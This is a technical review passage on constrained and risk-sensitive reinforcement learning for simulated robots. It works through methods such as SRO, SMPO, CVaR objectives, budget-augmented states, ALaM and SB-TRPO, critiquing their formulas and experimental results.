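A Lagrangian method multiplies cost by the same λ in every state. Kwon and colleagues argue that this makes training sensitive to how fast λ changes, because predicted costs vary so much in size between tasks. Their method, safety-regularised optimisation (SRO), scores each action by its share of the cost expected from the current state. The score lies between −1 and 0 however large the costs are. SRO adds it to the policy update, on top of any penalty the base algorithm applies.

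### How SRO scores an action

The score for action a in state s is

Q_safe(s, a) = − ( ∫ π(a′ | s) · Q_C(s, a′) da′ ) / (V_C(s) + ε)

where the integral runs over the actions a′ close to a. Q_C(s, a′) is the discounted cost expected after action a′, V_C(s) is its average over all the policy's actions, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The formula uses a neighbourhood because motor commands are continuous, so any exact command has probability zero.

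If the integral covered every possible action, it would equal V_C(s). Costs are never negative, so the integral over actions near a cannot exceed V_C(s), and Q_safe must lie between −1 and 0. A score of 0 can mean that the actions near a lead to no cost, or that the policy never takes them.

Suppose a robot near an obstacle has three possible actions, far enough apart that each neighbourhood contains only one of them. V_C is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.2, and ε is 0.01.

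| Action | Probability | Q_C | Probability × Q_C | Q_safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left, towards the obstacle | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | −0.45 |
| Go straight | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | −0.54 |
| Steer right, away from it | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three scores add up to almost exactly −1, and would still do so if every cost were a hundred times larger. SRO divides a fixed total penalty among the actions in proportion to how much each contributes to the expected cost.

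The policy then trains on an augmented value,

Q_aug(s, a) = Q_R(s, a) + α · Q_safe(s, a)

where Q_R is the expected return and α is a number that the designer sets. Kwon and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1. Dividing by V_C makes α independent of the units of the cost, but it still depends on the units of the reward.

The policy gradient treats Q_safe as a constant, as PPO does with the advantage. Otherwise the gradient would also flow through V_C, and the policy could reduce the penalty on one action by making the others more dangerous. For example, if steering right had a cost of 20 instead of 0, V_C would be 8.2 and the score for going straight would improve from −0.54 to −0.15.

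An earlier version of the paper, *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, defined the score as 1 − π(a | s) · Q_C / (V_C + ε), which was supposed to lie between 0 and 1. But for continuous actions, π is a probability density, which can be far greater than 1, so the score could be negative. Replacing the density with the probability of a neighbourhood around the action fixes this. Dropping the constant 1 does not change which actions the policy prefers.

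### The algorithm

One round of training goes as follows.

1. Collect a batch of episodes, compute the advantages A_R and A_C, and train the critics V_R and V_C, as in PPO-Lagrangian.
2. Fit a third network, Q_C, so that Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s) matches A_C. Hold V_C fixed during this step.
3. For each action in the batch, add random noise to produce N nearby actions. Average π · Q_C over them and multiply by the size of the neighbourhood to estimate the integral.
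4. Divide by V_C + ε and put a minus sign in front. The result is Q_safe.
5. Update the policy as usual, with A_R + α · Q_safe in place of A_R.

A base algorithm with a multiplier, such as PPO-Lagrangian, also keeps its own cost penalty. SRO adds one more network and the N evaluations per action only during training, so the finished policy runs as fast as it would without SRO.

These steps follow the definition of Q_safe, but the published pseudocode differs from it in two ways that matter for reimplementation. It omits the minus sign in step 4, which would reward the policy for high-cost actions. It also holds V_C fixed in V_C's own loss, so that critic would never update. Both look like errors in the write-up, since the experiments could hardly have worked with either.

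The pseudocode also omits the size of the neighbourhood in step 3, and this error could easily remain in working code. Suppose a policy draws two motor commands independently, each from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The joint density at the most likely action is 0.64. If both standard deviations fall to 0.1 as the policy grows more certain, the density rises to 15.9. Without the size factor, the penalty on that action would grow 25-fold during training even though the danger had not changed, and it could go far below −1.

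### Less weight where there is more danger

Kwon and colleagues interpret SRO as a penalty whose weight depends on the state. If the neighbourhood is small, they argue, Q_safe is roughly −Q_C / (V_C + ε), and the augmented advantage becomes

A_R(s, a) − λ(s) · A_C(s, a), with λ(s) = α / (V_C(s) + ε)

An extra unit of cost counts less in more dangerous states. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the weight is 1.0 where V_C is 0.49, but only 0.05 where V_C is 9.99.

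This can lower return without reducing cost. At those weights, a robot in the safer state will give up 0.9 of return to avoid one unit of cost, while in the dangerous state it will accept an extra unit of cost for 0.1 of return. If it visits both states equally often, the two decisions leave its total cost unchanged and its return 0.8 lower. A Lagrange multiplier avoids this because it gives cost the same weight in every state.

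The weighting makes more sense if the aim is no violations at all. It is heaviest in states where the policy is already nearly safe, so it discourages the first step towards danger. It does much less to get the robot out of danger, which could be a serious weakness if the robot often starts an episode in a dangerous state.

The interpretation also leaves something out. Over a small neighbourhood, the integral is roughly Q_C multiplied by the probability that the policy picks an action there. Call that probability p(a). The score is then

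Q_safe(s, a) ≈ − p(a) · Q_C(s, a) / (V_C(s) + ε)

Kwon and colleagues drop p(a). The score for steering left would then be −10 / 2.21 = −4.5, which is outside the range they assume in the rest of their analysis. Keeping p(a) makes the penalty much weaker. In the two-command example, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a neighbourhood of radius 0.1, p(a) is about 0.02 even for the most likely action, so the weight in the safer state is 0.02 instead of 1.0.

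The missing factor also changes how the actions rank. In the table, steering left has five times the cost of going straight but gets the smaller penalty, because the robot rarely steers left. Suppose the reward advantages are 0.6 for left, 0.1 for straight and −0.4 for right. Steering right then scores higher than steering left only if α exceeds 2.2, compared with 0.22 under the simplified formula.

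SRO therefore pushes the policy towards actions it seldom tries. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and present it as a benefit, since a policy that explores more may find better behaviour. But an action may be rare because it is dangerous. Suppose the policy has only two actions, with equal rewards and costs of 10 and 2. The scores balance when the policy takes the costlier action one time in six, because 1/6 × 10 = 5/6 × 2. On its own, SRO would settle there, at an average cost of 3.3, although always taking the other action would reduce the cost to 2. If one of the actions had no cost, its score would always be the best and the policy would move towards it.

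### What the theory guarantees

The main theoretical result, Proposition 1, is about policies that never incur a cost. For such a policy, Q_C is zero for every action it takes, so Q_safe is also zero and the augmented objective equals the ordinary return. Among these policies, the same one is therefore optimal under SRO and ordinary reinforcement learning. This result is reassuring but weak, because a fixed penalty β has the same property (β times zero is zero) and the proposition does not establish whether training will reach a policy without violations.

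The augmented objective may well favour a policy that commits violations, because Q_safe never goes below −1 and the penalty therefore never exceeds α. Of the four routes across the floor, A had a return of 20 and a cost of 60, B had 17 and 20, and C had 10 and 0. With α = 1, a robot committed to A scores at least 19, which is more than it could score on B or C. C scores highest only if α is above 10. B never scores highest, because Q_safe is almost exactly −1 for a robot committed to either A or B, even though A costs 60 and B costs 20.

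SRO alone is therefore a poor substitute for a cost constraint. It works better when added to a method whose multiplier can keep growing until the cost falls.

Kwon and colleagues also extend the guarantees of TRPO and CPO to SRO. If an update does not lower the augmented objective, then by simple arithmetic the return can fall by at most α times the improvement in the safety term. With α = 0.5 and a safety term that improves from −0.8 to −0.6, the return can fall by at most 0.1. It is less clear whether TRPO's steps avoid lowering the augmented objective. TRPO's proof assumes a reward that does not change with the policy, but Q_safe depends on the policy's probabilities and its expected cost, so the proof does not carry over without further argument.

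Kwon and colleagues' extension of CPO's bound on overshoot does not give a tighter guarantee than CPO already had, however large α is. The bound depends on how large the cost advantage can be, and they derive a maximum that falls as α rises. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, α = 1 and ε = 0.01, that maximum is about 20,100. But the cost advantage can never exceed 100 under these conditions, as they note earlier in the same derivation. Raising α lowers their maximum towards 100.01 but never below it, so it always stays above 100.

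### Training results

The case for SRO therefore rests on experiments. Kwon and colleagues trained the point robot and the small car on Goal, Button, Push and Circle, for eight combinations of robot and task. They used three random seeds and a cost limit of zero. Each run lasted two million steps, a fifth as long as the runs by Belouadah and colleagues. The simulator changed physical properties such as gravity and friction at the start of every episode.

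The table compares PPO-Lagrangian with and without SRO at α = 1. The figures are averages over the last 20 rounds of training, with the spread across seeds.

| Task | Return without SRO | Return with SRO | Cost rate without SRO | Cost rate with SRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 18.2 ± 0.8 | 17.0 ± 1.4 | 3.4% ± 0.2 | 2.8% ± 0.4 |
| Point-Button | 10.8 ± 1.6 | 9.7 ± 0.6 | 2.9% ± 0.2 | 2.4% ± 0.4 |
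| Point-Push | 0.24 ± 0.19 | 0.36 ± 0.20 | 1.2% ± 0.3 | 0.6% ± 0.2 |
| Point-Circle | 30.9 ± 3.5 | 26.1 ± 4.9 | 13.4% ± 6.7 | 2.2% ± 1.3 |
| Car-Goal | 15.9 ± 1.0 | 16.4 ± 0.6 | 3.4% ± 0.5 | 3.6% ± 0.5 |
| Car-Button | 8.6 ± 1.3 | 8.1 ± 1.2 | 3.6% ± 0.4 | 3.8% ± 0.2 |
| Car-Push | 0.02 ± 0.09 | −0.01 ± 0.10 | 1.1% ± 0.1 | 1.0% ± 0.2 |
| Car-Circle | 11.5 ± 0.4 | 11.4 ± 0.6 | 2.6% ± 0.2 | 1.7% ± 0.6 |

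The cost rate fell on six of the eight tasks and rose slightly on Car-Goal and Car-Button. The ranges are clearly separated only on Point-Circle and Point-Push, and on Point-Push the robot earned hardly any reward with either method. No policy came close to the limit of zero.

SRO's best result by far was on Point-Circle, where it cut the cost rate by 84 per cent and the return by 16 per cent. Kwon and colleagues describe the improvement as 520 per cent, which is how far the old cost rate exceeds the new one. PPO-Lagrangian's runs differed greatly, with a spread of 6.7 points, so a single bad run could have inflated the gap. But luck is an unlikely explanation, because SRO's cost rate was also low at the other three values of α (4.6 per cent at 0.05, 2.9 per cent at 0.1 and 3.6 per cent at 0.5).

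It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the SRO term. At α = 0.05, the term changes an action's value by at most 0.05 if the code follows the definition, yet the cost rate fell by two-thirds. This is plausible only if the reward advantages in this task are also small. The policies may also have received different inputs. In the main experiments, Kwon and colleagues gave the standard methods the true physical properties and gave their own variants an estimate inferred from the robot's recent motion. They found that this estimate sometimes worked better than the true values. If the SRO runs in the table used it, part of the improvement may be due to the better input.

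A larger α did not reliably make the policies safer. On Point-Button and Point-Push, the lowest cost rate came at α = 1. On Car-Goal it came at 0.05, and the cost rate then rose steadily with α.

Adding SRO to RCPO improved return more than safety. At α = 0.1, the return rose on six of the eight tasks, while the cost rate fell on four and rose on the other four. On Car-Button, the return rose from 5.7 to 7.7 with the cost rate almost unchanged at 1.9 per cent. These results are at least as consistent with the SRO term encouraging exploration as with it discouraging danger. Circle was again the exception, with the point robot's cost rate falling from 2.5 to 1.0 per cent and its return from 30.8 to 26.0.

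The best result in the table, for PPO-Lagrangian with SRO on Point-Circle, was a cost rate of 2.2 per cent and a return of 26.1. Plain RCPO had a slightly higher cost rate on the same task, 2.5 per cent, but a return of 30.8. Switching from an unsafe PPO-Lagrangian policy to RCPO could have solved most of the safety problem on this task with almost no loss of return.

### Scaling the reward by predicted cost

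SRO adds a cost term to the value of an action. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) introduced Safety Modulated Policy Optimization (SMPO), which multiplies the reward instead. SMPO starts from a simple rule that, at each step, adds the cost so far in the episode to the future cost that a critic predicts. If the total is within the limit d, the robot keeps its reward; otherwise, a large negative number replaces it.

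A rule with a jump in it has no useful gradient, so SMPO multiplies the reward by a smooth factor,

f = ( b^d / (b^d − 1) ) · (1 − b^(total − d))

With Zhang and Guo's settings (b = 3 and d = 25), the factor stays near 1 for most of the budget and then drops very fast.

| Total cost, past and predicted | 0 | 20 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor on the reward | 1 | 0.996 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 | −2 | −8 | −242 |

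The critic's prediction depends on the policy, so the factor does too. SMPO lets the gradient pass through this dependence, which SRO deliberately blocks. This adds a second term to the policy gradient that makes an action less likely if the critic predicts a high cost after it. The term is tiny when the total is 20 and more than two thousand times as strong when the total is 27. In tests on two Goal tasks, the return rose much more slowly without this term and varied more between runs.

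Two further measures keep the robot from becoming too cautious early in training. The limit starts at 50 and falls to 25 over the first 1.5 million steps. Without this, the return on the harder Goal task was much lower. The critic's loss also includes 0.1 times its squared prediction, to prevent overestimates. The best prediction is then the usual target divided by 1.1, and because each target contains the next prediction, the shrinkage compounds. This lowers the effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9. As a result, a hazard 20 steps ahead counts for about 11 per cent of its cost in SMPO's critic, compared with 82 per cent in an ordinary one.

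Zhang and Guo tested SMPO on six Safety Gym tasks for 10 million steps, with three runs per method. On all six, SMPO's cost stayed close to the limit of 25 and its return was higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. CPO's return was similar to SMPO's on the harder Goal task with both robots, but its cost was far higher. Raising b from 2 to 4 made the policy keep to the limit better but slightly lowered its return.

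Multiplying the reward works as intended only if the reward is positive. In the Goal task, the robot earns a negative reward when it moves away from the target. If that reward is −0.1 and the total cost is 27, the modified reward is +0.8, so the robot is rewarded for moving away after it has exceeded the cost limit. A robot that stands still inside a hazard earns zero reward, which stays zero after multiplication, so SMPO does not penalise it. Shifting all rewards above zero would remove the problem but could change the task, for instance by rewarding the robot for making an episode last longer.

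SMPO counts the cost of the current episode, so it comes closer than a Lagrangian method to enforcing a limit on each episode. But the policy that Zhang and Guo describe takes only the robot's current state as input, which doesn't include how much of the budget has been used. The same action may receive the full reward after 2 units of cost and a heavy penalty after 24. Adding the cost so far to the policy's input would be an obvious improvement.

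### Penalty critics behind a shield

Putting predicted cost directly into the policy gradient predates SRO. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) needed it to make a shield work in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*. Their shield simulates possible futures in a learned model of the environment and, if a violation is too likely, switches to a backup policy trained only to avoid cost.

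The main policy trained on reward alone, so it kept proposing the direct route through a hazard, and the backup policy kept braking. Returns varied widely between runs. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the two policies competing for control. They gave the main policy information about cost by changing its gradient in one of three ways. In each, G is the return from the current step onwards and G_C is the corresponding cost.

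- The simple penalty critic replaces G with G − α · G_C. This is a fixed penalty weight under another name.
- The probabilistic logic version uses w · G − α · G_C, where w = exp(−δ) and δ is how much the action raises the cost expected under the backup policy. If an action raises that cost by 2, only 14 per cent of its return counts. (The published formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent, but the accompanying explanation requires it.)
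- The counter-example version also scales G, using a weight that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the cost of a simulated future passes a threshold. The policy then learns little from the reward in futures that end in a violation.

Like SMPO, the last two scale the return according to predicted cost, but their weights are never negative, so they cannot turn a negative return into a positive one.

Goodall and Belardinelli trained robots from camera images on three tasks, with five seeds. They compared the methods with a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains its policy inside a learned simulator. After a million steps on the easier Goal task with the point robot, the simple penalty had 9,354 violations and a return of 17.3, compared with 24,996 violations and a return of 19.2 for the Lagrangian method. Only the penalty runs used the shield, so this comparison does not isolate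 the penalties' effect.

Of the three penalties, the simple one had the fewest violations on every task in these short runs. But in runs of 10 million steps on the easier Goal task, its return ended at 16.6, compared with 19.5 for the probabilistic logic version and 18.7 for the counter-example version. Goodall and Belardinelli say the simple penalty appeared to diverge, and they do not yet understand the convergence of the other two.

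### Which one to use

SRO is worth trying when a designer already trains with a Lagrangian method, wants as few violations as possible, and still finds the cost too high. It is easiest to justify when costs differ greatly in scale between tasks, because α does not need retuning for each one. The designer should compare it with simply changing the base algorithm, using the same inputs and more than three seeds. SRO is a bad fit where unusual actions are risky, as with a robot arm near people. It also suits tasks with one kind of harm better than tasks where some violations are far worse than others, because dividing by V_C hides differences in severity between states.

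SMPO suits tasks with a budget for each episode and a reward that is never negative. One example is a delivery robot that earns points for every parcel and may spend at most 25 seconds per trip in a restricted area. The policy should receive the remaining budget as an input.

A penalty critic is the natural choice if a shield will run alongside the policy, because it teaches the policy to stop proposing actions the shield would block. The simple version is enough for a short training run. For a long one, the versions that also scale the return look safer, though the evidence comes from a single task. If there is no shield and average cost must stay below a limit, an adaptive multiplier is still the better starting point.

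## Rare disasters and limits of zero

An adaptive multiplier controls the average cost, but very different policies can have the same average. Suppose a steady policy has a cost of 10 in every episode, while a disaster-prone policy has a cost of 1,000 in 1 per cent of its episodes and no cost in the rest. Both average 10, so both satisfy a limit of 25. Over the worst 5 per cent of episodes, the steady policy still averages 10, but the disaster-prone policy averages 200, because disasters make up a fifth of those episodes.

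A limit on the average cost restricts the worst episodes only loosely. Costs are never negative, so the worst 5 per cent of episodes can average up to 20 times the overall mean. With a limit of 25 dangerous steps per episode, that is up to 500.

Rare disasters also make the average cost hard to estimate. A batch of 20 episodes from the disaster-prone policy has an 82 per cent chance of containing no disaster, and its measured cost is then zero. An ordinary multiplier would therefore fall in about four rounds out of five, even with a limit of 5, which this policy exceeds.

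### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost over the worst share α of episodes. The cost at which this tail begins is the value at risk (VaR). If C is the total cost of an episode, then

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + (1/α) · E[ max(0, C − ν) ] }

and the minimum is at ν = VaR. For the disaster-prone policy with α = 0.05, ν = 0 gives 0 + 20 × 10 = 200, while ν = 100 gives 100 + 20 × 0.01 × 900 = 280. (Some papers write 1 − α for the same level, and papers about returns average the lowest returns instead of the highest costs.)

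This formula makes CVaR trainable. With ν fixed, the excess max(0, C − ν) is just another episode cost, so the usual policy gradient applies to it. Because ν is at a minimum, a small shift in it has no first-order effect, and the gradient can ignore it. From a batch of N episodes with a measured VaR of ν̂, the estimate is

∇CVaR ≈ (1/(αN)) · Σ over episodes with C > ν̂ of (C − ν̂) · Σₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

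Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which makes the actions taken in the worst episodes less likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor published the version for returns in 2015. Chow and colleagues then used CVaR as a constraint on cost, with the Lagrangian

J_R − λ · ( ν + (1/α) · E[ max(0, C − ν) ] − d )

Training now adjusts ν as well as the policy and λ. It raises ν when more than a share α of episodes have a cost above ν, and lowers it when fewer do. With a limit of 25 on cost in the worst 5 per cent of episodes, the steady policy meets the limit and the disaster-prone one exceeds it.

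### Why the tail is slow to learn

At α = 0.05, the estimator discards 95 per cent of the episodes, so the robot needs 20 times as much practice to get as many useful episodes as it would in ordinary training.

The discarded episodes are also the best ones. If the robot happens to find a good way around a hazard, that episode falls outside the tail and the policy learns nothing from it, a problem that Greenberg and colleagues named "blindness to success" in 2022. The gradient can even vanish. Suppose an untrained robot spends the whole episode in danger in 60 episodes out of 100, at a cost of 1,000 each. The measured VaR is then 1,000, so no episode exceeds it and the estimated gradient is zero, although the other 40 episodes show how to do better.

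*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) reports such failures in a maze where the short route to the goal passes a guard and a longer route avoids it. Reaching the goal earns 16 points. The guard is there 20 per cent of the time, and a robot that passes it then loses an average of 32 points. With α = 0.05, the plain CVaR gradient did not learn to reach the goal in any of six training runs. A PPO version found the safe route in two runs, settled on the guarded route in one and failed to reach the goal in three.

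Their remedy keeps every episode but caps its return. If R is the return and K is the VaR of the best policy, maximising E[min(R, K)] gives a policy with the best possible CVaR. All six runs with the cap found the safe route. The equivalent for costs is to minimise E[max(C, ν)], which treats all episodes with a cost below ν as equally good.

The right cap depends on the best policy, which nobody has before training, so Mead and colleagues estimate the cap from recent batches and set a floor under the estimate, such as the CVaR of a robot that does nothing. Setting the floor to the true optimal VaR worked best in two other tasks but badly in the mazes, where the robot settled on the short route before it had discovered the long one.

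### Critics that predict the spread of cost

A critic can learn from every step, including those in good episodes. An ordinary cost critic predicts only the mean, but a distributional critic also predicts how much the future cost varies. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang, Simão and colleagues published in 2021, predicts the mean and the variance. If G is the discounted cost from the current step onwards, then G = c + γG′, where G′ is the cost from the next step onwards, and so

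E[G²] = c² + 2γc · E[G′] + γ² · E[G′²]

The critic can therefore learn the spread one step at a time, as it learns the mean. WCSAC then treats the cost as normally distributed, which gives a simple formula for the tail:

CVaR_0.05 ≈ mean + 2.06 × standard deviation

This estimate replaces the mean cost in the Lagrangian. For the disaster-prone policy, whose standard deviation is 99.5, it gives 215, close to the true 200. But a normal curve is a poor model of a cost that is nearly always zero and occasionally very large. For the worst 1 per cent, where the multiplier on the standard deviation is 2.67, the estimate is only 275, while the true figure is 1,000.

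Predicting quantiles avoids assuming a shape for the distribution. CVaR is the average of the VaRs, which are quantiles, at every level from 0 to α. Luo and Delage (2026) use this fact in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* and train the policy on a weighted sum of the usual CVaR gradient and a gradient for these quantiles. A critic can learn the quantiles from all the data.

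To learn the 10 per cent quantile of the return, the critic raises its prediction by 0.1 units when the outcome is better than predicted and lowers it by 0.9 units when the outcome is worse. These changes balance when 10 per cent of outcomes are worse than predicted. The algorithm uses the same numbers as the action's advantage, so every step contributes to the policy update. It also changes the quantile level during the episode. After a poor reward, the robot needs a better outcome in the rest of the episode to reach the same total, so the algorithm raises the level.

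In a maze with one square of very uncertain reward, Luo and Delage set α to 0.1 and collected 20 episodes per update, so the plain CVaR gradient used only about two of them and failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping earned high returns but did not take the safe route in all ten runs, whereas the new method settled on it quickly. In a moon-landing task where landing on the right added a large random reward, only the new method learned to land on the left nearly every time.

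The maze comparison may be unfair to capping, because it used the optimal VaR, which performed badly as a floor in Mead and colleagues' mazes. Luo and Delage leave open whether their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start. Both papers optimise the tail of the return, and neither tests its method with a separate cost and limit. For a robot with a cost limit, they offer better ways to estimate the tail term in Chow and colleagues' Lagrangian, but no one has yet shown that the combination works.

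### Making the remaining budget part of the state

Some designers want a limit on every episode, not just on the average of the bad ones. The policy then has to take account of how much cost the robot has already incurred. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the limit, and each step changes it by the rule

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ, with z₀ = d

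While z is zero or more, the robot earns its normal reward. Once z is negative, it earns −n at every step, where n is a large number the designer picks. The table shows this for a robot with a budget of 2.

| Step | Cost of the step | Budget before the step, γ = 0.9 | Budget before the step, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.22 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.36 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
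| 4 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 5 | | −0.62 | −1 |

Before step 4, the budget is below 1 in both columns, so a policy that receives z can learn to avoid another dangerous step. With discounting, the budget grows again while the robot stays safe. Starting from 0.44, it would exceed 1 after eight more safe steps and allow another dangerous step. A designer who wants a fixed number of dangerous steps per episode should set γ to 1 in this rule.

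The change affects only the environment, so PPO, TRPO or soft actor-critic can train on it without modification. A designer can also train one policy for a range of limits by randomising the starting budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), a paper on learning from recorded data, also puts the budget in the state, and extends the method to several dangers with a separate budget for each.

Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the strict problem as n grows. With a finite n, the robot may still risk exhausting the budget. Suppose a short cut earns 3 extra points but has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. With a reward discount of 0.99, the penalties afterwards add up to about 100n, so the expected loss is about n. Ignoring the reward it would also forgo, the robot takes the short cut whenever n is below 3. A very large n prevents this but creates a sharp drop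 in the values at z = 0, which a network struggles to fit. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) raises a related objection: constraints that must hold with probability one can cause problems for dynamic programming, and probably for deep reinforcement learning too.

Under this formula, training also gives the robot no reason to leave a hazard once its budget is negative. Costs cannot restore the budget, so the robot earns −n for the rest of the episode whatever it does. A robot that might exceed its budget after deployment needs a separate rule for what to do next, such as stopping or switching to a backup policy.

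#### Simmer: starting with a tight budget

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) argues that the state should include the budget even when the limit applies only to the average. For example, suppose two safe paths cross inside a hazard, one with its dangerous stretch before the crossing and the other with it after. A robot at the crossing that cannot tell how it got there may combine the two dangerous stretches and go over the limit. On a pendulum task, adding z to PPO-Lagrangian nearly eliminated violations of the average limit, while the version without z had trouble converging.

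The Simmer method also changes the starting budget during training. It begins with a strict budget and loosens it as the policy improves, because bursts of violations were smaller under tighter budgets. One version uses a proportional-integral controller to raise the budget when the measured cost is below the schedule and lower it when the cost is above. Another learns by trial and error whether to raise, keep or lower the budget.

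On Safety Gym, Simmer raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Combined with the PID multiplier, it earned about the same return as the PID multiplier alone, generally with a lower safety cost during and after training. It did not prevent the first burst of violations, and it needed more training because the robot in effect learns a series of policies.

SMPO tightens its limit during training instead, which makes sense in a simulator. Loosening is the better choice when early violations do real harm.

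### A multiplier for every state

An average over episodes can also meet the limit even when the predicted cost from some states exceeds it. Suppose half of all episodes start in the open, with a predicted cost of 0, and half start beside a hazard, with a predicted cost of 40. The average of 20 satisfies a limit of 25, so a single multiplier falls and the penalty weakens everywhere, including beside the hazard. A per-state constraint requires the predicted cost from each state to be within the limit, so each state needs its own multiplier.

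A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so a network λ(s) has to output the multiplier for each state. Earlier work trained this network by raising its output wherever the predicted cost was over the limit. This oscillates even more than training with a single multiplier. Raising λ beside a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby, and once the policy stops visiting the hazard, the network can lose the penalty it learned there.

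Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, make two changes in their method, ALaM. They calculate a target for each state,

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ · (V_C(s) − d))

and train the network to match it, as in ordinary supervised learning. They also add a squared penalty to the policy's objective. This gives the policy an effective weight equal to the target immediately, before the network has caught up, much as the proportional term does in a PID controller. With ρ = 0.1 and a current λ of 1 everywhere, the weight becomes 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.5 beside the hazard and 0 in the open.

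ALaM raises ρ by 1 per cent whenever the overall violation exceeds 1/ρ, and caps ρ at 5. Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes that the networks fit their targets exactly and that cost is a convex function of the policy. The convexity assumption is generally false for a neural network.

Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with soft actor-critic and tested it on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of four million steps each. It had the best overall balance of return and cost. A single multiplier and the earlier multiplier network both oscillated, while PID control was steadier but often had lower return. Oscillations increased when they kept the squared penalty but trained the multiplier network the earlier way, so the supervised target accounts for part of the gain. The comparison with P3O is less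 informative, because P3O learns only from fresh data and four million steps is a short run for such a method.

Maps of the learned multipliers show where the policy faces the heaviest penalties. In the Goal task, the multiplier around an obstacle rose with the robot's speed, as it should, since a fast robot needs more room to brake. Inside the obstacle, the multiplier fell with speed because a fast robot gets out sooner. This is the same weakness of binary costs seen earlier.

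### When the limit is zero

For a collision with a person, the natural limit is d = 0, but the ALaM target can then never be lower than the current λ, because predicted costs are never negative. Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 in their tests to keep the policies from becoming too cautious.

A single multiplier has the same problem. With a limit of zero, its update adds η · J_C, which is never negative, so λ can never fall. With η = 0.035, one bad batch with an average cost of 100 raises λ by 3.5. Training may therefore go from a penalty too weak to prevent violations to one so heavy that the robot stops attempting the task. The zero-duality-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not apply here, because it requires a policy with a cost strictly below the limit, and no policy can have a cost below zero.

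CPO has no lasting multiplier, but it ignores the reward whenever it cannot reach the limit in one step, which can be most of the time when the limit is zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example. A robot at a junction can stay where it is and earn nothing, or enter a corridor where one turn at the end leads to a reward and the other to a hazard. As long as the robot sometimes takes the wrong turn, entering the corridor more often raises its cost, so CPO never makes entering more likely. If the untrained robot enters 30 per cent of the time, it will never enter more often than that, although the best policy always enters and always turns the right way.

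#### SB-TRPO: a fixed share of the possible reduction

Safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO) asks for less at each update. Let c_min be the lowest cost that any policy within the permitted step size can achieve. The update is

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_k) − β · (J_C(π_k) − c_min) and average KL(π_k ‖ π) ≤ δ

If the current cost is 12 and the lowest reachable cost is 8, then β = 0.75 requires a cost of at most 9. The update picks the policy with the highest return that meets this limit. With β = 1, the cost would have to fall to 8, as in CPO. In the corridor example, a smaller β lets the update correct the wrong turn without also making the robot avoid the corridor.

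SB-TRPO calculates the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then mixes them. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4. With β = 0.75, the mixture has to lower the cost by 3, so the cost step gets a weight of 5/6, since (1/6) × 2 − (5/6) × 4 = −3. If the reward step alone lowers the cost enough, it gets all the weight.

Wagner and colleagues prove that, in small problems with exact updates, the cost converges to the lowest achievable level. For β below 1, the return also converges to the best possible at that cost. The guarantee for a neural network is weaker, since a small enough step lowers the true cost if the gradients are exact, but training has only noisy estimates. The program's final check also accepts any step that does not raise the estimated cost, so it does not enforce the promised share.

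#### Results on the harder tasks

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on the harder level of the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks and on two Velocity tasks. They gave the other methods a limit of zero, used β = 0.75 throughout and trained each policy five times for 20 million steps. Each cell below gives the average return, then the share of episodes without any violation.

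| Task | SB-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 7.5, 99% | 13, 81% | 0.96, 99% |
| Point-Push | 0.43, 79% | −0.65, 78% | −1.6, 77% |
| Car-Push | 0.53, 71% | −0.21, 89% | −1.4, 93% |
| Point-Goal | 2.4, 68% | 0.11, 79% | −1.5, 86% |
| Car-Goal | 2.1, 66% | 0.29, 75% | −0.89, 82% |

SB-TRPO made some progress on every task, while CPO had a negative return on all four Push and Goal tasks. But SB-TRPO's cost was far from zero. On Point-Goal, 32 per cent of episodes had a violation and the average cost was 18, so the episodes with violations averaged about 56 dangerous steps. This policy would still count as safe under a benchmark that limits the average cost to 25.

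Some of SB-TRPO's advantage comes from holding the other methods to a limit of zero. When Wagner and colleagues relaxed it to 15, RCPO's return on Point-Goal rose from zero to 1.0, counting violating episodes as zero, and 71 per cent of its episodes were free of violations. SB-TRPO's return on the same measure was 1.6, with 68 per cent of episodes free of violations. But on the swimmer's Velocity task, RCPO with the relaxed limit broke the speed limit in every episode, compared with 2 per cent of episodes for SB-TRPO. The right relaxed limit depends on the task, and designers who use SB-TRPO don't have to find it.

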